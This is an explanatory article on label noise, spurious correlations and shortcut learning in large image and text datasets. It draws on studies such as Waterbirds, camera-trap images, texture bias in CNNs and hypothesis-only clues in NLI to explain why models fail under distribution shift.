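# Label noise and spurious correlations in large training datasets, and why models trained on them fail under distribution shift

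## Label errors, shortcuts and distribution shift explained

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. For a model that sorts photographs, each example is an image with a label naming what it shows, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. A careful person can check a few thousand examples, but nobody can check the millions or billions of captioned images, medical scans and web pages used to train a large model today, and these collections have faults. Some labels are wrong, which researchers call label noise. Other faults can exist even when every label is correct. For example, most photographs of ducks have water in them, so water is associated with the label "duck" even though it does not make a bird a duck. A model can learn either kind of fault and still do well on test images from the same collection, but fail on images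 from elsewhere.

### Where the training signal comes from

Labels traditionally come from people paid to look at each item. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often such people err in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes with known correct labels, and had three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk relabel each of the 50,000 training images. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, 40.20% of the new labels were wrong. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so these rates probably overstate how often people mislabel sharp photographs.

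Human labels are expensive, so builders of large datasets often use weak labels, which are obtained cheaply and indirectly. A weak label might be a hashtag, the text around an image on a web page, or a diagnosis that software extracts from a doctor's report. Many of these labels can be noisy, meaning that they give the wrong class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, put the share of wrong labels in real datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%.

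A caption is a weak label that isn't drawn from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with text. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the text, and training makes the angle between the two vectors small when the image and text belong together. Some pairs are poorly matched. A holiday snapshot of a dog may carry the caption "best day ever", which isn't false but describes the picture poorly. Researchers call this noisy correspondence, and *ReCon* (2025) puts it at roughly 3% to 20% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions, a web-crawled dataset of some 3.3 million images.

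Much of the data used to train current models has no labels, and the training task comes from the data itself. *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching* (2025) describes the two main methods. In masked modelling, the training program hides part of the input and the model predicts it from the rest. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered views of one image, such as two crops, and the model learns to give them similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different images apart.

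Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, which is close to masked modelling. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, point out that this is classification with tens of thousands of classes, where the "label" is the token that comes next. Garbled text from decoding errors or abandoned websites therefore acts like a run of wrong labels. They trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens mixed in. Even at 20%, the prediction error on clean text rose by only about 1%. Their explanation is that gibberish rarely begins like ordinary text, so what a model learns from it has little effect on its predictions for ordinary text.

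That result depends on the kind of gibberish. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, noted that real junk, such as the hash codes in software logs, uses a small set of characters. When they inserted random tokens from a set of five, some training runs diverged, meaning the error rose sharply and stayed high. Deeper models were more prone to this. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise, while none of the comparison runs on clean text did.

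With unlabelled medical images, "noise" usually refers to traces of the equipment rather than label errors. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, cite the metal tokens that appear in chest X-rays and differ between hospitals. A model trained to match crops from the same scan can do so partly by encoding the scanner, because both crops share its contrast and grain.

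### Three kinds of label noise

The percentage of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage. It matters more where the errors fall, and researchers describe this with a noise transition matrix, *T*. The entry *T*(i, j) is the probability that an item whose true class is i carries the recorded label j. Each row adds up to 1, and a dataset without errors has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For two classes of bird the matrix might look like this:

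| True class | Recorded as landbird | Recorded as waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 birds of each class. Then 50 landbirds and 200 waterbirds have the wrong label. The overall noise rate is 12.5%, but 17.4% of the 1,150 images labeled "landbird" are mislabeled, compared with 5.9% of the 850 labeled "waterbird".

This is class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the image's true class. Uniform noise is the special case in which every class has the same error rate and a mislabelled item is equally likely to get any of the other labels. With noise rate τ and c classes, the diagonal entries of the matrix are 1 − τ and all the others are τ/(c − 1). If the noise were uniform at the same 12.5% rate, both rows of the bird matrix would have 0.875 for the right label and 0.125 for the wrong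 one.

In instance-dependent noise, the probability of a label error varies with the image, so *T* becomes a function of the input rather than one matrix for the whole dataset. For example, a distant, blurred duck is easier to mislabel than a close-up. Human errors follow this pattern. Wei and colleagues found that their workers confused trucks with automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs, and statistical tests showed that the errors also depended on features of the individual images. Yet most of the training methods in the 2020 survey by Song and colleagues assumed that errors were independent of the image, because that case is much easier to analyse.

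More data helps as long as the largest number in each row of *T* is on the diagonal. The most common label for a clearly recognisable waterbird is then still "waterbird", and with enough examples the errors average out. If a wrong label becomes the most common one for some type of image, more data of the same sort reinforces the wrong answer. In CIFAR-100, the label that workers gave most often to shrews, streetcars and pine trees was wrong. And if labellers go by the background when they cannot make out the bird, label noise and the spurious correlation between bird and background make each other worse.

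### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the model is used. For a bird, the bill and feet are core features. A spurious correlation links some other property to the label in the training data but does not hold everywhere the model is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Two models can train on the same duck photographs, and only one may end up relying on the water. People often use the two terms interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this distinction, building on an earlier account by Robert Geirhos and colleagues of shortcuts as unintended solutions that still do well on the training data.

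The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds really do spend their time on water, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would show that correlation. But if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and nobody signed the others, the signature would predict the label only because of how the pictures were collected. A larger and more representative sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. The data alone cannot determine which features are spurious, because that depends on the task. Someone classifying habitats would treat the water as the core feature and the bird as spurious.

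Definitions of spurious correlation do not quite agree. Statisticians call any correlation spurious if it is not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that such a correlation can be stable and useful. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one predicts the other quite well although neither causes the other. A model that only has to predict can use a correlation like this as long as it lasts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) accordingly calls a feature spurious when its frequency within a class changes between training and test data.

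*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a spurious feature to add information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not during use. Taken literally, this excludes the simplest bird photographs, where the bird is in plain view and determines the label, so the water adds no information. The definition suits cases where the core feature is hard to make out, which may well be where models are most likely to rely on a shortcut.

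### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers usually classify it by what changes, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) does. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes.

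In-distribution accuracy is measured on data from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data from a different one. The two tend to rise together, so researchers also report effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. In medicine, the standard check is external validation, which tests a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

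A test set split off at random from the training data measures only in-distribution accuracy. Relying on a shortcut, or spurious feature, can improve performance on such a test, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model.

### A worked example

A dataset might contain 10,000 correctly labeled photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. In 95% of them the bird is on its usual background, so 4,750 waterbirds are on water and 250 on land, while 4,750 landbirds are on land and 250 on water. One rule labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever it shows water, regardless of the bird. Another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time, because some birds are hard to identify.

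| Test set | Share of birds on usual background | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the training data | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The background rule's accuracy equals the share of birds on their usual background. On the first test set, the rule is five points more accurate than the bird rule, so anyone choosing between the two on that evidence would pick the one that later fails. The type of shift depends on which part of the picture a rule uses. It is covariate shift if the rule uses the whole picture, since a duck on grass is still a waterbird, but concept shift if the rule uses only the background, because the chance that a picture with water shows a waterbird falls from 95% to 5%.

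Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem without any new photographs. To measure it, researchers split the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The background rule scores 0% on all three test sets, while the bird rule scores 90% if its mistakes are spread evenly across the groups.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned this example into a real dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water with the same 95% and 5% split. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained until it fitted every training example (interpolation) reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. With early stopping, average accuracy was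 still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, close to what the pure background rule would score.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test in which a Waterbirds model received images with the bird region blanked out. The model still classified 91% and 97% of the images correctly in the two groups where the background matched the bird, compared with 30% and 35% in the other two. The blanking relied on the model's own image segments, so parts of the bird may have remained visible.

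### Pre-training and linear probes

Few people now train an image model from scratch. Most start with a model already trained on a large general dataset, a step called pre-training, and adapt it to a downstream task such as identifying bird species. One way to do this with little compute is a linear probe, which freezes the pre-trained model and trains only a simple classifier on top. The frozen model turns each image into a vector of internal features, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of them. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy shows how easily the classes can be told apart from the pre-trained features.

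A model can therefore inherit faults from data that the downstream user has never seen. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a version of CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. The model classified each image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. It scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% in the worst group, and the dataset's 95% split cannot have caused that gap. They also found that CLIP's vector for a whole scene lies close to the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the background alone, so the background remains in the features, where a linear probe can detect it.

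Training can remove a model's reliance on the background. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and trained the model to give all the versions the same vector. A linear probe on the new features exceeded 90% accuracy in the worst group, even when the probe's training data had no birds on unusual backgrounds. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues had raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0% by training the network to reduce the error of its worst group instead of the average error, but they had to know which group each training image belonged to. The pasting method doesn't need group labels, but it requires knowing beforehand that the background should be removed.

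The background of an image, unless it has been removed, also affects how confident a model is. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) let three frozen models decline to answer when the gap between their top two scores was small, with a threshold meant to have them answer for about 80% of images. The share of images answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-answered group than overall, and swapping the background behind a bird changed the gap between the scores.

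Faults in the training data don't always cause failures in use. Label errors can average out if they are spread evenly, and a model that recognizes ducks by the water behind them works as long as the ducks in its images are on water.

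## Early trust in very large datasets with noisy labels, from 2011

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether image datasets are fair samples of the visual world. If they were, no classifier could beat guessing at which dataset an image came from. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets then common in object recognition and trained a simple linear classifier to name the source of images it had not seen. It got 39% right, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

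Some of the differences were deliberate, since some datasets focused on whole scenes and others on single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, had a lot of racing cars.

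They also trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which reaches 100% when every image with a car ranks above every image without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own datasets and 27.5% on the other five. The datasets also differed in difficulty, so bias doesn't explain every such gap. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet or PASCAL VOC scored higher on the other datasets, two of which were very easy, than on their own.

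### The same test on web-scale data

Researchers tried to reduce dataset bias by collecting far more images from far more places. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether this had worked on three datasets: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, a modern network identified which dataset new images came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

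The network had not simply memorised its training images, since the test images were new. As a further check, Liu and He drew three pretend datasets at random from YFCC. When the sets were small, a network could memorise which image belonged to which set, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed information from images to find out what lets a classifier tell which dataset an image came from. Their classifier scored 82.0% on the original images and 73.2% on the outlines of objects alone. It scored 48.5% on each image's average colour alone, which helped partly because YFCC photographs are darker. A text classifier still reached 63.8% using only a one-sentence description of each image, written by a captioning model.

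Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a less interesting cue, the original size of the images. This size differs between datasets, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels for training leaves faint traces of it. They gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Shrinking all the real images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging them, which removes some of the traces, cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

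To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters, using features from a model pre-trained without labels. The clusters matched the datasets for 46.95% of images, which they call near chance, although chance is 33.3%. Clustering can also miss differences in content, because it groups images by whatever varies most, such as dogs against beaches. Two datasets can both contain dogs and beaches but differ in how many they have and how people photographed them. Captions should contain almost no information about image size, so the 63.8% that Zeng and colleagues got from them is hard to explain unless the content differs too. Image size probably accounts for much of the 84.7%, but not all of it.

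Models can also tell text datasets apart. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered and deduplicated the text in similar ways. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which of the three a passage came from, and it was right 74.8% of the time. On C4 against FineWeb alone it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the model's accuracy to about 72%, so formatting explained only part of its success.

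Text generated by language models also carries the fingerprints of their training data. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three models, each trained on a different corpus. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.15% of the generated passages, almost the same as its 89.76% accuracy on real passages.

Mansour and Heckel found that a language model trained on a single source does worse on text from other sources. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on C4 scored 30.5 on C4 but 54.8 on another web corpus, DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on an equal mix of seven corpora scored 33.4 on DCLM-Baseline and beat all the single-source models on two independent benchmarks. Liu and He also got their best average result from an equal mix, in their case of six image datasets. Both teams kept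 the total amount of training data constant, so the gains came from its variety.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Larger datasets needed cheaper labels, and in the mid-2010s it was unclear how many errors a network could tolerate. One well-known result gave reason to worry. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. Several networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

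When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on new images. This is expected if random labels contain no rule to learn.

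Within a year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported much more encouraging results in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. About ten of those 100 were correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit accounted for about 10. A network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of test digits. With ten random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, another reached 70% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's top five guesses.

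Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, so more noise left fewer correct labels to learn from, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels the same. Rolnick and colleagues also reused the same images for the random labels, so one picture of a 7 might appear with many different labels, which could have discouraged memorisation. But the results were essentially the same when they used other MNIST images for the random labels.

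### Why uniform noise cancels out

Under uniform noise with K classes and noise rate r, the right label has a share of 1 − r among images of any one class, and each wrong label has a share of r/(K − 1). The right label is therefore the most frequent one as long as

1 − r > r/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in r gives r < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, any share of wrong labels below 90% is tolerable. At r = 0.6, the right label has a share of 0.40 and each wrong label about 0.067, so the right label is six times as common as each wrong one, even though most labels are wrong.

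Standard training pushes a network's outputs towards the frequency of each label among similar images, and the network predicts the label with the highest output. Uniform noise lowers that output, here from near 1 to about 0.4, without changing which label has the highest. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a version of this for certain kinds of network. As the dataset grows, these networks' accuracy approaches the best possible, provided that the noise rate stays below (K − 1)/K.

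The amount of data needed depends on how much more often the right label appears than any one wrong label. The right label's expected lead in the count grows in proportion to the number of similar images, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. At r = 0.6 with ten classes, the lead reaches two standard deviations after about 13 images. In the most extreme MNIST experiment, where the lead is one label in 101, that takes about 8,500 images. This fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that, to reach 90% accuracy, their network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

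In their own explanation, each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made their networks more tolerant of noise.

### Why patterned noise does not

The cancelling depends on errors being spread over many classes. If 60% of wolves are down as huskies, the error rate for wolves is the same 0.6 as before, but all the errors fall on one label. For 1,000 photographs of wolves in a ten-class dataset, the labels would be roughly as follows:

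| Recorded label | Uniform noise | Patterned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 400 | 400 |
| Husky | 67 | 600 |
| Each of the other eight classes | 67 | 0 |

A network trained on the patterned labels learns to label wolves as huskies, and more data makes this worse. With 11 photographs of wolves, the majority label is "wolf" by chance about a quarter of the time. With 101 photographs, that happens about 2% of the time, and with a million, essentially never.

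The same problem can occur even when the error rate for a whole class is low. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 wolves stand in snow, 150 of those are labelled "husky", and every other label is right. Only 15% of all wolves then have the wrong label, but 60% of wolves in snow do, so a network that can detect snow will learn to label those wolves "husky".

Rolnick and colleagues tested patterned noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. They made some wrong digits more likely than others, in some runs favouring the digits that networks most easily confuse. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. But they didn't go beyond equal frequency, so they didn't test the wolf case, where the wrong label is more common than the right one. Their label errors also depended only on the digit's class, not the individual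 image, so the experiment didn't cover anything like the snow example.

### From 300 million images to 3.5 billion

Real web labels contain both kinds of noise. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels using web page text, links and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. Some of the errors were clearly patterned, such as the confusion of tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

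Despite the noisy labels, pre-training on JFT-300M before training on ImageNet raised a network's ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in images, average precision rose from 34.3% to 36.7%. When Sun and colleagues pre-trained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. They wrote that scale seemed able to "overpower noise in the label space".

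Overlap between the datasets could have inflated the scores, since 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing those images made little difference. A more serious limitation is that there was no correctly labelled copy of JFT-300M for comparison. The experiment shows that a larger amount of noisy data worked better than a smaller amount, and that pretraining on a large noisy dataset worked better than no pretraining, but it can't show how much the label errors hurt performance.

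Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, came closer to measuring that. They trained networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. Hashtags are very noisy labels, for reasons that *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out: #cat describes what is in a picture but #repost does not, and people leave out most of the tags that would apply. Even so, the largest network, pre-trained on 940 million images with hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's classes, reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet after further training on that dataset. Networks trained on ImageNet alone levelled off at around 79.6%, however large they were.

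Mahajan and colleagues then deliberately added noise to the labels of a billion images by replacing a share of the hashtags with random ones, drawing popular hashtags more often. After pre-training, they trained only a linear probe on ImageNet, because retraining the whole network might have hidden the effect of the noise. Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and replacing 25% lowered it by around 2%.

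Those losses were small compared with the steady damage that Zhang and colleagues measured, partly because a network has much less opportunity to memorise at this scale. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, passing over them many times. Mahajan and colleagues passed over their full 3.5 billion images only about twice, and they concluded that their networks were too small to fit the data fully. Such a network has to rely on what many images have in common, so random errors mostly average out.

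### What nobody had measured

The hashtag experiment provides little evidence about patterned errors, because the replacement hashtags were unrelated to the image. Whatever patterned errors Instagram users make were already in the billion images used in every version of the experiment, including the one without added noise, so comparing the versions could not reveal their effect. Other researchers again studied controlled noise in pre-training from 2023.

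A bigger gap was that none of the four groups tested a finished classifier on a differently collected dataset, as Torralba and Efros had done with cars in 2011. Zhang and colleagues and Rolnick and colleagues tested on held-out images from their training datasets. Sun and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues used other datasets, but they first trained the final classifier, or the whole network, on labelled images from each one and then tested on more images of the same kind. Their main results therefore still measured in-distribution accuracy.

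## The discovery that accurate models rely on shortcuts, from 2017

In 2017, researchers began testing high-scoring models on examples where a shortcut and the intended rule lead to different answers. Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran an early test on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. When they added simple distracting sentences to the passages, the accuracy of the best models fell drastically, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) recount in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Similar tests followed for photographs and for pairs of sentences. The models in those tests are now several generations old, and later work has confirmed some of the findings and corrected others.

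### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona illustrated the problem with three photographs of cows. Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, identified the cow in an Alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two photographs of cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

Three pictures are little evidence, so Beery and colleagues ran their main experiment on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes between images, and each site has its own mix of species, so a network can gain accuracy by recognising the site. They used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and on images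 from nine sites that were not in the training data.

| Input | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping removed most of the background and cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background was partly responsible. But the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, perhaps because lighting and cameras also differ between sites and a box around an animal still contains some background.

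Moving a model to another region makes the problem worse, because some of the species are also new. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes finding the animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 images to study this kind of shift, as in *WildIng* (2026).

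Backgrounds also affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count the parts. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and removing the backgrounds raised this by 21.09 points. The backgrounds seem to have prompted the models to give the usual number instead of counting. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that standard evaluations often can't detect such effects, because they report one overall score without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its surroundings. Other researchers built the CounterAnimal dataset to test CLIP on animals in uncommon settings.

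### Shape against texture

A network can also rely on the wrong property of the object itself. Many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image models of the 2010s, combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. CNNs did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but this was weak evidence against that belief because such pictures look very different from the training photographs.

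Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images that kept more of the look of photographs but contained contradictory evidence. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The set had 1,280 images in 16 classes, made from pictures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a class. The shape bias is

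shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which leaves out answers that match neither. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%.

To test whether the training data caused networks to rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of repainted images, even after training on them. A network could therefore do fairly well on ImageNet using tiny patches, with little need to learn whole shapes.

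A network that learned shapes could still classify ordinary photographs accurately. A ResNet-50 trained on both versions of ImageNet, then further on the original alone, got 76.72% of ordinary ImageNet images right, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.

### Whether image models still favour texture

The 2018 result, one of the best-known findings about image models, was partly a product of the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) noted that style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, which gave texture an advantage over shape. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have favoured shape.

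Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 by 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

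| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

They concluded that older CNNs depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The columns are not quite comparable, because by their own measurements this smoothing leaves about half the texture, while the finer shuffle leaves under a fifth of the shape. Still, the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy under the shuffle, which keeps the texture almost intact, so texture alone was not enough for it.

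Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias ratio doesn't reflect how often models are right, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored models by how highly they ranked the correct class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. The new test measures how well a model can use shape and texture separately, not which it favours when the two conflict.

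Models trained on much larger datasets lean towards shape, as Kim and colleagues found for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Using the original 2018 images, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues measured a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8% in vision-language models that answered multiple-choice questions (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). This was well above ResNet-50 but below people. Rewording the question could move the shape bias between 49% and 72%.

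Texture bias persists in smaller models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly follow texture on a small-image version of the conflict test, and that adding language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. The closest evidence for newer vision-language models comes from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), in which Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues blended the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 60.4% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. Fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture, so this doesn't measure texture bias directly, but it shows that these models still differ from people and from each other.

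### Classifiers that read half the question

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

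Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. A classifier normally can't tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise it hasn't seen, so this one should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, that label is right 34.3% of the time, but the classifier was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more kinds of text, the classifier reached about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

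The clues came from how workers wrote the hypotheses. They often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never", and an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example described two dogs running through a field as animals outdoors. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, so length was another clue. But even the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so no single word identified many of them.

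A dataset can contain such clues without every model relying on them, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The model had learned more than the clues, since 72.7% is far above guessing, but its overall score overstated its ability.

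Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If we remove every contradiction containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed when language models, rather than people, write the hypotheses. Current models have also probably seen the old test sets. *MorphNLI* (2025) reports traces of SNLI's clues in explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and suggests that the dataset was in the model's training data.

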